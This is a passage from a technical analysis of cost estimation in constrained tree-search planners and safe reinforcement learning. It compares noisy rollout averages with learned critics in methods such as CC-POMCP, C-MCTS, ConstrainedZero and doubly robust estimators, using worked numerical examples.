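The result changes if there is a third route that earns 12 and has a true cost of 0.12, just over the limit. If the robot simulates each route 100 times and takes the most rewarding one that passes, its average reward is about 10.3 and its expected cost about 0.085, compared with 10 and 0.08 for always taking the short route. With five such routes and independent estimates, the average reward rises to 11.7 and the expected cost to 0.113, which is over the limit.

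If a cost limit affects the agent's behaviour, it rules out some policy that earns more reward. By following that policy only occasionally, the agent can exceed the limit by an arbitrarily small amount. So there are always more rewarding plans just over the limit, which the planner could accept if noise makes their estimated cost too low.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose estimate is too low. In the earlier group of ten routes, each with a true cost of 0.12, at least one route passes in 98% of searches, and the lowest estimate averages about 0.07.

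Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007.

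To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true costs of routes like these average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error of 100 rollouts is about 0.032, so the estimate and the prior average get roughly equal weight. An estimated cost of 0.08 becomes about 0.10, right at the limit. The planner becomes more cautious because its estimates are deliberately corrected for noise.

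A tree search compares far more than ten plans. Many of them share steps, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller than it would be for the same number of separate routes, but it is in the same direction. An action with an underestimated cost has a penalised value that is too high, so CC-POMCP is more likely to choose it. The planner then uses the low estimate to update $\lambda$. On its own, this would make CC-POMCP take too much risk.

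### How noise can turn into caution

A safety margin directly makes a planner more cautious when its cost estimates are noisier, because the margin grows with the standard error. CC-POMCP has no margin, but its multiplier $\lambda$ could have a similar effect, because the planner sets $\lambda$ to zero whenever an update would make it negative. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses the same rule in CPOMCPOW.

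Replacing the negative values of a noisy quantity with zero raises its average. For a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rises to about $0.4\sigma$. Because $\lambda$ can't go below zero, an underestimated cost can't lower it once it reaches zero, but an overestimated cost can still raise it.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simplified robot that always takes the short route and updates $\lambda$ after each rollout with a fixed step size $\alpha$. A collision raises $\lambda$ by $0.9\alpha$, and a safe journey lowers it by $0.1\alpha$ unless $\lambda$ is already zero. The route's average cost is below the limit, so the correct value of $\lambda$ is zero, but in the long run $\lambda$ averages $1.8\alpha$.

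This is a deduction from the update rule, not a published finding, and the effect may be small. The robot switches to the long route only when $\lambda$ exceeds 43, so the step size would have to be about 24 for the average $\lambda$ to get that high. CC-POMCP also uses running averages and shrinking steps, which make the updates less noisy. When the limit rules out the most rewarding policy, the correct $\lambda$ is positive, so the floor at zero matters less.

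Noise can also make a planner cautious if the planner stops sampling an action after a few bad rollouts. Suppose it simulates the short route ten times, abandons it if two or more rollouts end in a collision, and otherwise runs another 90. Every rollout is an unbiased sample, but the final estimate averages 0.104, which is above the limit. The average is too high because the 90 extra rollouts correct a lucky start, but the planner collects no more data after an unlucky one.

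A tree search has a milder form of this problem, because it spends fewer simulations on actions that look worse. Its exploration bonus eventually makes it try them again, but the search may run out of time first. This is also a deduction, and it works against the selection effect. So we can't tell from theory which way noise pushes a tree search planner unless we know how the planner samples its actions.

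### Underestimated costs in reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied the effect of noisy cost estimates more directly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy over many episodes. They mostly report that the agent underestimates costs and exceeds its cost limit.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies SAC-Lag, an off-policy method that reuses data from earlier policies to train a cost critic and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is positive, the policy moves towards actions with low predicted costs, including actions whose costs the critic has underestimated. TD learning then uses those low predictions as targets for earlier states, so the error can spread and grow.

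They tested this on two tasks by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 episodes under the current policy. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit. Wu and colleagues then trained several critics and replaced the single prediction with

$$\bar Q_C + k\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\bar Q_C$ is the critics' average prediction and $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation between them. With $k = 2$, the estimates were too high instead of too low, and the policy met the limit much more reliably.

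This is close to a controlled comparison, because only the cost estimate changed. Without the margin, the errors led to excessive risk. Wu and colleagues warn that the margin can reduce reward by ruling out policies that are within the limit. Their full method therefore adds a penalty term that stabilises training. The critics then disagree less, and this lower uncertainty shrinks the margin, so the policy can be less cautious and move closer to the limit.

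*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It also adds a margin based on several critics, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that the critics underestimated costs in two methods that learn from fresh data, CPO and PID Lagrangian (which adjusts $\lambda$ with a feedback controller). Across several tasks, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than average costs over 1,000 episodes.

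PID Lagrangian is a useful test of the zero-floor argument. In the version that Gao and colleagues build on, one term raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost rises between updates but has no effect when it falls. If successive estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $s$, this term averages about $0.56s$ even when the true cost doesn't change, so noise should push $\lambda$ up. But PID Lagrangian still exceeded the limit in some of their tests, so this upward push was not always enough to keep the cost within the limit.

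The theoretical part of their explanation is weaker than the measurements. In Q-learning, zero-mean noise leads to underestimation because the target is the lowest predicted cost at the next state. For methods like CPO and PID Lagrangian, they assume that the critic underestimates the cost of one policy and show that it then also underestimates the cost of the updated policy. They don't explain why the initial error is downward.

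Their remedy, MICE, remembers states where the agent recently incurred a cost. It compares the current state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{d_i^2 + \xi}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th remembered state and $\xi = 0.001$. A state identical to a remembered one contributes 1 to the sum, and a distant state contributes almost nothing. MICE scales the extra cost and adds it to the TD target. It raises the scaling factor when the critic's predictions are too low and lowers it when they are too high. To judge this, it uses the total costs of sampled episodes, so the correction itself depends on Monte Carlo estimates.

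Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and on four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and they trained each method six times for ten million steps. MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was based on, with similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training and got higher reward than Saute and Simmer, two methods designed to avoid violations altogether. The paper shows these results as learning curves without a table of rewards or violation rates, so it is hard to tell how much the extra safety raised or lowered reward.

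When a constant of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the memory-based cost, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A larger fixed addition to the cost estimate can therefore reduce reward without making the agent safer.

These results don't transfer directly to tree search, because a rollout average has different errors from a critic, whose errors come partly from the neural network and, in SAC-Lag, from old data. The results still show that inaccurate cost estimates don't automatically make an agent cautious, even when it uses a Lagrange multiplier.

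### CC-POMCP with a million simulations

The evidence for the noise explanation comes mainly from Rocksample, where CC-POMCP earned less reward than C-MCTS even with $2^{20}$ simulations per decision. If the total cost of a simulation has a standard deviation of 1, the average of $2^{20}$ independent simulations has a standard error of $1/1{,}024$, or about 0.001, compared with a cost limit of 1. If the search divided its simulations evenly among the 16 actions of Rocksample(11,11), each action would get 65,536 and the standard error would be only 0.004.

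An error of this size can't explain much lost reward. A planner with a 95% margin would stay only 0.007 below the limit. The rover can avoid all cost by never using its sensor, so by the earlier mixing argument the planner would lose less than 1% of the reward difference between the best policy and the safest one.

However, simulations in a search tree are not independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error levels off at 0.1, no matter how many simulations the planner runs. Choices deeper in the tree are also based on far fewer visits. The calculation therefore rules out ordinary sampling error at the root, but not errors that persist because of how the search collects its samples. TD learning might avoid some of these errors, but so might a better search procedure.

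The result on Rocksample(11,11) also suggests a problem other than caution. A rover that starts in the left-hand column and drives straight out on the right exits on its 11th move, when the exit reward of 10 is worth about 6.0 after discounting. Because this plan incurs no cost, a planner that was merely too cautious should earn at least as much, but CC-POMCP averaged 5.26. That average is over only 100 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

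Because the function that $\lambda$ should minimise is convex, a local optimum can't explain the stuck multiplier that Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect on this problem, although they propose it as the cause. The multiplier can still stop at the wrong value if its steps shrink too fast or its cost estimates are systematically wrong.

They also mix two kinds of spread when they explain the role of variance. They write that CC-POMCP is conservative because the cost of an episode varies greatly with the initial layout. But each search starts from one layout, which the planner can observe except for the quality of the rocks. Differences between layouts therefore increase the spread of costs across the 100 test episodes without adding noise to the cost estimate in any one search.

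### What else changed in C-MCTS

Besides changing the cost estimator, C-MCTS dropped the multiplier at deployment, pruned the tree and learned costs from a separate simulator. Any of these other changes could have brought its cost closer to the limit.

The training procedure also tunes the planner to the cost limit. The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how far below the limit the average cost may be when data collection ends. In the main experiments $\epsilon$ was 0.1, so the average cost had to be between 0.9 and 1. C-MCTS then tests the planner with the new critic and repeats the process until the planner meets the limit. Parthasarathy and colleagues also chose the starting step size separately for each problem: 8, 4 and 12 for the three sizes of Rocksample. A planner tuned this way should end up close to its limit even if its cost estimates are no less noisy.

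Ordinary MCTS succeeds with the best $\lambda$, which is more informative because it suggests that averaging rollouts doesn't by itself make a planner cautious. But ordinary MCTS also has no allowance to update between moves, so the comparison can't show whether over-caution comes from a badly chosen $\lambda$ or a faulty allowance rule.

Jamgochian and colleagues tested the minimum-cost backup in LightDark by changing only the planner's backup. Two first actions appeared to exceed the cost limit under the ordinary backup but not under the minimum-cost one. Their expected cost should have been zero, because the agent could still avoid the costly region afterwards. Random errors would mostly cancel across 50 searches, so the high estimates must be biased. With the minimum-cost backup, the share of simulations that tried the better of the two actions rose from 19% to 33%. A biased cost estimate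 can therefore make a search more cautious, but the test covered only the first decision, so it doesn't show how much reward the agent would gain over a whole episode.

### Threshold UCT and the number of simulations

Threshold UCT also relies on rollouts, but it was much less cautious than CC-POMCP, especially in Manhattan. A rough calculation suggests that CC-POMCP's cost estimates were not very noisy there. If each of ten independent orders has a 50% chance of being late, and each late order adds 0.1 to the cost, the total cost has a standard deviation of 0.16. With 349 simulations, the standard error is below 0.01, or below 0.03 if only a tenth of them tried a given action. Both figures are well below the nonzero cost limits, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.6.

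Kurečka and colleagues also ran CC-POMCP with different search times. The longest searches had about 4.5 times as many simulations as the shortest, which would roughly halve the standard error if the samples were independent.

| Task | Simulations per move, shortest and longest search | Average cost within limit, shortest and longest search |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 500 and 2,298 | 58% and 59% |
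| SoftAvoid, small | 451 and 2,117 | 92% and 92% |
| Avoid, large | 584 and 2,634 | 73% and 77% |
| SoftAvoid, large | 560 and 2,587 | 90% and 91% |
| Manhattan | 78 and 349 | 93% and 94% |

If noise was keeping CC-POMCP's cost below the limit, longer searches should have brought the cost closer to the limit, and its measured average would then have exceeded the limit more often. That didn't happen on any task. This is only weak evidence against the noise explanation, because a planner's cost can move closer to the limit without crossing it, and longer searches improve the planner in ways other than reducing noise.

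### Random traps and fixed traps

Comparing the Avoid and SoftAvoid tasks is another way to test the effect of noise. On the large maps, they use the same layouts, cost limits and other settings. Stepping on a trap has a 2% chance of adding a cost of 1 in Avoid, while in SoftAvoid it always adds 0.02. The expected cost is the same, but its standard deviation is 0.14 in Avoid and zero in SoftAvoid.

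If random costs were the main cause of CC-POMCP's caution, the planner should be much less cautious in SoftAvoid. But Kurečka and colleagues describe it as extremely conservative on the larger environments in general, which include SoftAvoid. In half of the settings the robot also never slips, so SoftAvoid has no chance events. The cost of a simulated path then varies only because the search and the rollouts choose different actions.

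Avoid also differs from SoftAvoid in that a trap that causes damage ends the episode. If the robot could still collect 20 pieces of gold, a 2% chance of damage lowers its expected reward by 0.4, as well as raising its expected cost. Even a planner that ignored the cost limit would have reason to avoid traps, so caution loses less reward in Avoid than in SoftAvoid. A difference in lost reward between the tasks could therefore come from this rule instead of from noise.

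The safety results are not directly comparable either, because random costs also make the test results noisier. Suppose a policy has a true cost exactly at a limit of 0.3. In Avoid, the average over 300 runs has a standard error of 0.026, and the policy would pass the statistical test only about 60% of the time. In SoftAvoid, the average is much more precise, so the same policy would almost always pass. The rewards would be easier to compare if Avoid were changed so that the episode continues after a trap causes damage.

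### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive test would use one planner and change only its cost estimate. It would keep the same tree search, starting value of $\lambda$, step sizes for $\lambda$ and rule for updating the allowance. CC-POMCP on the small grid maps would be a good choice, because these have only about 1,000 states and a linear programme can find the best policy within the limit. That policy gives an exact reference for measuring lost reward.

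The planner would run with three kinds of cost estimate. The first would be the average cost of a fixed number of fresh rollouts. The second would be the exact expected cost of those rollouts, which removes the random error but keeps the bias from their exploratory actions and default policy. The third would be the exact expected cost of the policy the agent will follow, which removes both the random error and the bias.

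The number of rollouts per update should also vary, for example from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, so that the standard error halves each time. The number of updates to $\lambda$ has to stay fixed. CC-POMCP normally updates $\lambda$ after every simulation, so a longer search reduces noise and also gives $\lambda$ more time to settle. The published comparisons change the noise and the number of updates together.

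Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause of lost reward | More rollouts per update | Exact cost of the rollouts | Exact cost of the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Loss shrinks | Loss disappears | Loss disappears |
| Biased cost estimate | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss disappears |
| Multiplier or allowance rule | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss remains |

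The causes may also interact. If noise raises $\lambda$ and slow convergence keeps it high, exact costs and a good starting $\lambda$ would each remove part of the loss. Running the planner with noisy and exact costs, from both a random and a good starting $\lambda$, would show whether they do.

The experiment would need more episodes than the earlier tests, but the number would still be practical. The small maps have five pieces of gold worth 1 each, so the reward of an episode has a standard deviation of at most 2.5. With 5,000 episodes per version, the difference between two average rewards would have a standard error of at most 0.05. The test should also include a version of the planner with a safety margin. Noise is known to reduce that version's reward, so if the experiment failed to detect the loss, it would be too insensitive to rule out a similar effect in CC-POMCP.

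## Whether a learned estimate's bias is safer than a sampled estimate's noise

A planner can estimate cost by averaging rollouts, with an error that shrinks as it adds more of them, or by using a learned cost critic, which returns the same estimate every time but may be wrong.

Suppose a critic's prediction for the robot's short route is off by a fixed 0.03, so its squared error is 0.0009. The average of $n$ rollouts has an expected squared error of $0.0736/n$, so the critic is more accurate by this measure only when $n$ is below about 82.

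The planner can also mix the two. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, do this when they train language models on maths problems, where a fixed value model predicts the average reward and a few sampled answers give a second estimate. If the sampled average gets weight $w$, the expected squared error is

$$w^2\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\Delta^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma^2},$$

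where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the average and $\Delta$ is the model's error. For the short route with 100 rollouts, the best weight is 0.55. The typical error is then 0.020, compared with 0.027 for the rollouts alone and 0.030 for the critic.

In practice $\Delta$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the gap between the critic's prediction and the rollout average, and they count the gap as model error only if its square exceeds the largest variance the average could have. For $n$ rollouts with costs of 0 or 1, that variance is $1/(4n)$. If the critic predicts 0.11 and the rollouts average 0.08, the gap counts only after about 278 rollouts. Until then the critic gets all the weight, so the short route appears to break its limit of 0.10. Their method also draws more samples when the two estimates conflict, which would help here.

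A smaller squared error doesn't always lead to better decisions. If a critic predicts 0.05 for the short route, the planner always correctly accepts it, whereas a planner that averages 100 rollouts wrongly rejects it in 18% of searches. But if the critic makes the same error on a route with a true cost of 0.12, it predicts 0.09, and the planner always wrongly accepts that route.

### Errors that repeat

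A learned critic makes the same error whenever a situation recurs, whereas rollout errors are independent from one decision to the next because each search draws new rollouts.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 journeys and can choose between the long route, whose cost is below the limit, and a more rewarding route with a true cost of 0.12, which is above it. If the critic predicts 0.09, the robot takes the more rewarding route every time and has about 120 collisions, when the limit allows 100. If the robot instead estimates the cost from 100 rollouts per decision, random errors lead it to take that route on about a third of its journeys, and it has about 46 collisions in total.

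A critic's errors can also add up within a journey. If it overestimates the cost of each of ten corridors by 0.003, the total is 0.03 too high, whereas independent errors of that size would partly cancel.

Independence is less helpful when the planner can try again. If the robot waits and replans each time it rejects the dangerous route, every search is another chance to accept it by mistake. Within ten searches, there is a 98% chance that the robot accepts the route.

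A consistent error is also easier to find. About 740 test journeys on the short route give a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to detect a critic that is off by 0.03 before anyone relies on it, but the test covers only that route.

### Where a critic's error comes from

A critic has little basis for predicting costs in states that were missing from its training data. If the building never held more than five people during training, the critic's prediction for fifty is a guess. Even an ensemble like the one in C-MCTS may not reveal the problem, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

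A learned estimate can also be wrong because the policy has changed. Suppose a cautious robot takes the long route on three of every four journeys from the hallway. A critic trained on those journeys learns a cost of 0.0275 for the hallway. The cost from there is 0.08 for a robot that always takes the short route. More data from the cautious robot would not correct the critic's prediction for this second robot.

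*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey of research on language models, describes two further errors that come from the training method. One comes from starting the value network as a copy of a reward model, which served a different purpose. The other comes from giving distant outcomes exponentially less weight, as training methods often do. At a factor of 0.95 per step, an outcome 100 steps later has a weight of 0.6%, so a collision at the end of a long episode would barely affect the predictions at its start.

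*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which a critic gives similar values to different states in the same episode. The critic is trained to predict the same final outcome for all of those states, which favours similar predictions. The effect became stronger as the number of states grew. A cost critic trained on whole-episode outcomes could have the same fault, and would then underestimate the cost of the most dangerous states and overestimate the cost of the safest.

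These errors can be hard to see in the usual training statistics. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a critic trained partly on its own predictions soon explained almost all the variance in its targets, because those targets contained its own errors, but policy training remained unstable. Training on complete observed returns removed this bias. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues avoided this measurement problem by checking cost critics against the average cost of whole episodes.

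### When the planning simulator is wrong

Rollouts can also be biased, because they reproduce the simulator's faults. If the short route's collision probability is 0.08 but 0.10 in the robot's simulator, it takes about 180 rollouts, instead of 82, to match a critic with an error of 0.03. If the simulator is off by more than 0.03, no number of rollouts can match the critic.

This is the best argument for training a critic in a more accurate simulator, as C-MCTS did in Safe Gridworld. It applies only when such a simulator is available, because a critic trained in the planner's own simulator has the same faults as the rollouts, plus any errors from training.

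Time pressure can also make rollouts biased. In *ProAct* (2026), a language model that plays games needs 3 to 6 seconds to choose a move, so using it to simulate games to the end is too slow. The method plays random moves instead, and can finish over 1,000 games of the puzzle 2048 in under 3 seconds. Averaging the results of that many games leaves little noise, but the average estimates the value of random play rather than the model's own play.

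### How ConstrainedZero uses a failure critic

ConstrainedZero, the planner with a learned failure probability, builds on BetaZero, which adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero to problems with hidden states. Training alternates between playing episodes with tree search and fitting a neural network to the results. The network receives a summary of the agent's belief about the hidden state, such as the mean and standard deviation of its position. Its three outputs, called heads, suggest actions, predict future reward and predict the probability of failure.

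The search uses these predictions at each new node and at its depth limit. It averages the failure estimates up the tree, so an estimate can still include the risk of exploratory actions. The search picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus among those whose estimated failure probability is within the node's threshold. The action it finally chooses to execute has to meet the same threshold.

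The formula that combines immediate and later risk assumes that the two are independent. If each is 10%, the formula gives a combined risk of 19% before discounting. But if one hidden fault causes both, the true risk is 10%, so the formula makes the planner too cautious.

After each small adjustment, the planner moves the threshold into the range of the failure estimates at that node. If the target is 1% and the safest action has an estimate of 4%, the threshold rises to 4%, so at least one action is always available.

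Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In their version of LightDark, an agent unsure of its position must stop within one unit of the origin, and fails if it stops elsewhere. In the second problem, an aircraft adjusts its climb or descent to avoid another aircraft, with small penalties for alerts and reversals. The third is the carbon dioxide storage problem, where any leak is a failure. The target failure probability was 1% for the first two problems and 5% for the third.

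They also removed parts of the planner to see which ones mattered. Each cell gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward.

| Version | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% / 13.07 | 0% / −0.74 | 5% / 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% / 27.47 | 3% / −1.00 | 69% / 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1% / 1.86 | 32% / 0.00 | 100% / 6.87 |
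| Action head alone | 1% / 12.88 | 0% / −0.86 | 6% / 2.45 |
| Failure head alone | 80% / 0.05 | 0% / −1.62 | 0% / 0.00 |

The full planner's measured failure rates met all three targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a target of 1%, because one failure in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. On LightDark, the planner also did better than BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward, at every penalty size Moss and colleagues tried.

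The search without the network did much worse on two of the problems. That version also lacked the trained suggestions about which actions to explore, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using rollouts instead of a critic.

On LightDark, an agent that looked one step ahead and used only the failure head failed in 80% of runs. The head had learned from episodes played by the full planner, so the simpler agent probably failed because it reached situations where the head's predictions no longer applied.

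Keeping the threshold fixed made the planner far more dangerous, even though adjustment can only loosen the threshold, since the planner never applies one below the target. This may be because the selection formula gives every forbidden action a score of zero, so when all actions are forbidden, they tie and the planner chooses between them without considering risk. The adjusted threshold always leaves the safest action available. The simple ban that Lee and colleagues tested on Rocksample failed in a similar way.

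### What the conformal adjustment guarantees

Moss and colleagues took the threshold rule from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method by Gibbs and Candès (2021) for adjusting prediction intervals as new data arrive. The method widens the intervals if too many observations fall outside them and otherwise slowly narrows them. It needs no assumptions about how the data are generated.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the $t$-th estimate exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each update adds $\eta(\text{err}_t - \Delta_0)$ to the threshold, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta_0$ the target. After $T$ updates,

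$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \Delta_0 = \frac{\Delta_{T+1}-\Delta_1}{\eta T} .$$

The threshold always falls when it is above 1 and rises when it is below 0, so the numerator stays bounded and the right-hand side goes to zero. The share of errors therefore approaches the target in the long run.

In ConstrainedZero, however, an "error" means that the planner's own estimate of the failure probability exceeds the threshold, whether or not the agent fails. Suppose the threshold is 1% and every action has a true failure probability of 5%, but the network predicts 0.1%. No estimate exceeds the threshold, so the planner changes nothing and the agent fails five times as often as the operator allows.

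Even the guarantee about estimates is weak here. On LightDark, Moss and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001, for which the bound requires about ten million updates at a single node to bring the share of errors within one percentage point of the target. The equation above also stops holding when the threshold is moved into the range of the estimates. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may deviate from the target despite the proof. In their tests, larger step sizes led to more reward and more risk.

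A planner could get a guarantee about real failures by adjusting its threshold after each episode, tightening it when the agent fails. The guarantee would require that some threshold be strict enough to prevent failures. It would also cover only the average failure rate over time, so a robot could meet a 1% target while failing often in crowded buildings, if crowds were rare.

### Rollouts against a value network in language models

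Some of the most direct evidence for rollouts comes from language models, though it concerns reward rather than cost and involves no safety limit. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The usual method, PPO, trains a value network to predict the chance of success from each partial solution. VinePPO instead restarts the model from each partial solution, usually nine times, and averages the rewards.

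Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a value network with rollouts by estimating the true chance of success at each step from 256 continuations. The network's predictions were within 0.05 of this reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the rollouts. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, which they suspect happened because later steps looked less like the training data. Yet the network explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which would normally indicate a good critic.

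VinePPO also trained better models. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but the smaller model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time and the larger one in about two thirds. Raising the number of continuations from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy each time.

Nine rollouts would do much worse on the robot's short route. Their average is within 0.05 of the true cost only when exactly one rollout ends in a collision, which happens 37% of the time. In the maths problems, many partial solutions almost always succeed or almost always fail, so a few rollouts are enough to recognise them. It is harder to tell from a few rollouts that a collision probability of 0.08 is below a limit of 0.10.

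Later work confirms that standard critics are weak, but also shows that a better critic can help training even if it still judges single steps very poorly. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard critic could tell if the chance of success rose or fell between two points in a solution. Its accuracy was 50% early in training and 46% at the end. In their redesigned critic, each new token adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, as in Bayes' rule. With the language model held fixed, this raised accuracy from 50.7% to 52.7%. With the new critic, the average maths scores of two models rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO, without extra rollouts.

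Errors in a value network also do less harm in this kind of training than errors in a cost critic would do in planning. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that when a value estimate serves only as a baseline subtracted from the observed reward, its errors make the training updates noisier but don't bias them. A planner compares its cost estimate directly with a limit, so any bias in the estimate also biases the decision.

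### Short rollouts that end in a prediction

A planner can simulate the first few steps and let a critic predict the remaining cost. The earlier journey passes through ten corridors, each with a 0.8% chance of a collision. If the critic overestimates the cost of every remaining corridor by 0.003, simulating $k$ corridors in each of $n$ rollouts gives a bias of $0.003(10-k)$ and a variance of about $0.0079k/n$. The last three columns of the table give the typical total error.

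| Corridors simulated | Bias | 25 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

With 25 rollouts, the critic alone is best, and with 1,000, simulating the whole journey is best. With 100, stopping halfway is slightly better than either. Short rollouts also save time, and if the planner can run 200 half-length rollouts in place of 100 full ones, the typical error falls to 0.021.

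This calculation assumes that the critic is equally accurate everywhere. If its errors grow in later states, as they did in the VinePPO tests, a short rollout may end in a state where the critic's prediction is less accurate than at the start. The same risk applies to ConstrainedZero, because its search ends in a prediction at a fixed depth.

Language model training often blends all rollout lengths using a parameter $\lambda$. The resulting estimate uses one observed step and a prediction at $\lambda=0$, and the whole observed return at $\lambda=1$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.95, on the grounds that the critic becomes accurate after some initial training. *Le Critique* warns against low values because they amplify the critic's bias. The tests of standard critics by Kazemnejad and Wang support this warning.

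### A critic as a control variate

A critic can also reduce the noise of full rollouts without adding its own bias. An ordinary control variate needs a known mean, which a planner usually doesn't have for a critic's predictions. The doubly robust estimator avoids this by correcting the rollout one step at a time. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. For costs, the form given in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) is

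$$\hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\big(C_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the critic's prediction for an action, and $\hat V$ is the average of those predictions under the policy that the planner wants to evaluate. The factor $\rho_{0:t}$ is an importance sampling weight for rollouts that follow a different policy. If they follow the same one, the weights are 1 and the formula becomes

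$$\sum_t\gamma^tC_t + \sum_t\gamma^t\big(\hat V(s_t)-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The first sum is the ordinary cost of the rollout. The second averages to zero whatever the critic predicts, so the critic's errors don't bias the estimate.

Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability 4/7, and the critic predicts 0.11 for the short route and 0.04 for the long one, both 0.03 too high. Then $\hat V$ is 0.08. The estimator subtracts 0.03 from the cost of each short journey and adds 0.04 to that of each long one. These corrections cancel on average, so the estimate stays centred on the true cost of 0.05.

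The variance falls only from 0.0475 to 0.0463, because the corrections remove the randomness in the robot's choice of route but not in whether it collides. Jiang and Li point out this limitation, and prove that no unbiased estimator can do better when every history is a separate state and the transition probabilities are unknown. If the robot always takes the short route, the estimator is the same as a plain average. The benefit could be larger on Rocksample, where random rollouts vary in cost because the rover takes different actions.

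A planner that knows its simulator's transition probabilities can remove more of the noise by also correcting for which next state occurred. If it has to estimate those probabilities, it may add bias again. Jiang and Li bound this bias. With ten steps, a maximum predicted cost of 1 and a total error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities, the bound is 0.1, which equals the robot's whole limit.

The critic must also be trained on different data from the rollouts it corrects. One solution is to split the rollouts in half, train a critic on each half, and use each critic to correct the half it wasn't trained on.

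Jiang and Li tested whether the lower variance of doubly robust estimates helps a planner that keeps a safety margin. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, they chose among new policies by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each one's estimated reward. The policies chosen with doubly robust estimates were much better than those chosen with importance sampling. When they repeated the test with candidates designed to be bad, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling with 5,000 episodes of data. The test limited the risk of low reward, not of high cost, but it supports the claim that noisy estimates reduce reward when a planner keeps a safety margin.

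In *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Liu and Beam (2025) mixed this estimate with the ordinary average inside a tree search. At tic-tac-toe, their planner won 63 of 100 games against standard tree search with 20 rollouts per move, and 88 of 100 with 100 rollouts. On household tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways, it succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for standard search. A planner using importance sampling alone also won 57–82% of its tic-tac-toe games, so the critic's corrections account for only part of the gain.

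Liu and Beam's planner maximises reward without a cost limit, and the claim that it is unbiased would need closer checking before anyone applied it to safety. The ordinary tree average still includes exploratory actions, and the value estimates come from the same returns that they correct. Liu and Beam describe a cross-validation step to prevent this reuse, but their formula averages the results from all parts of the data, which equals the overall average when the parts are the same size.
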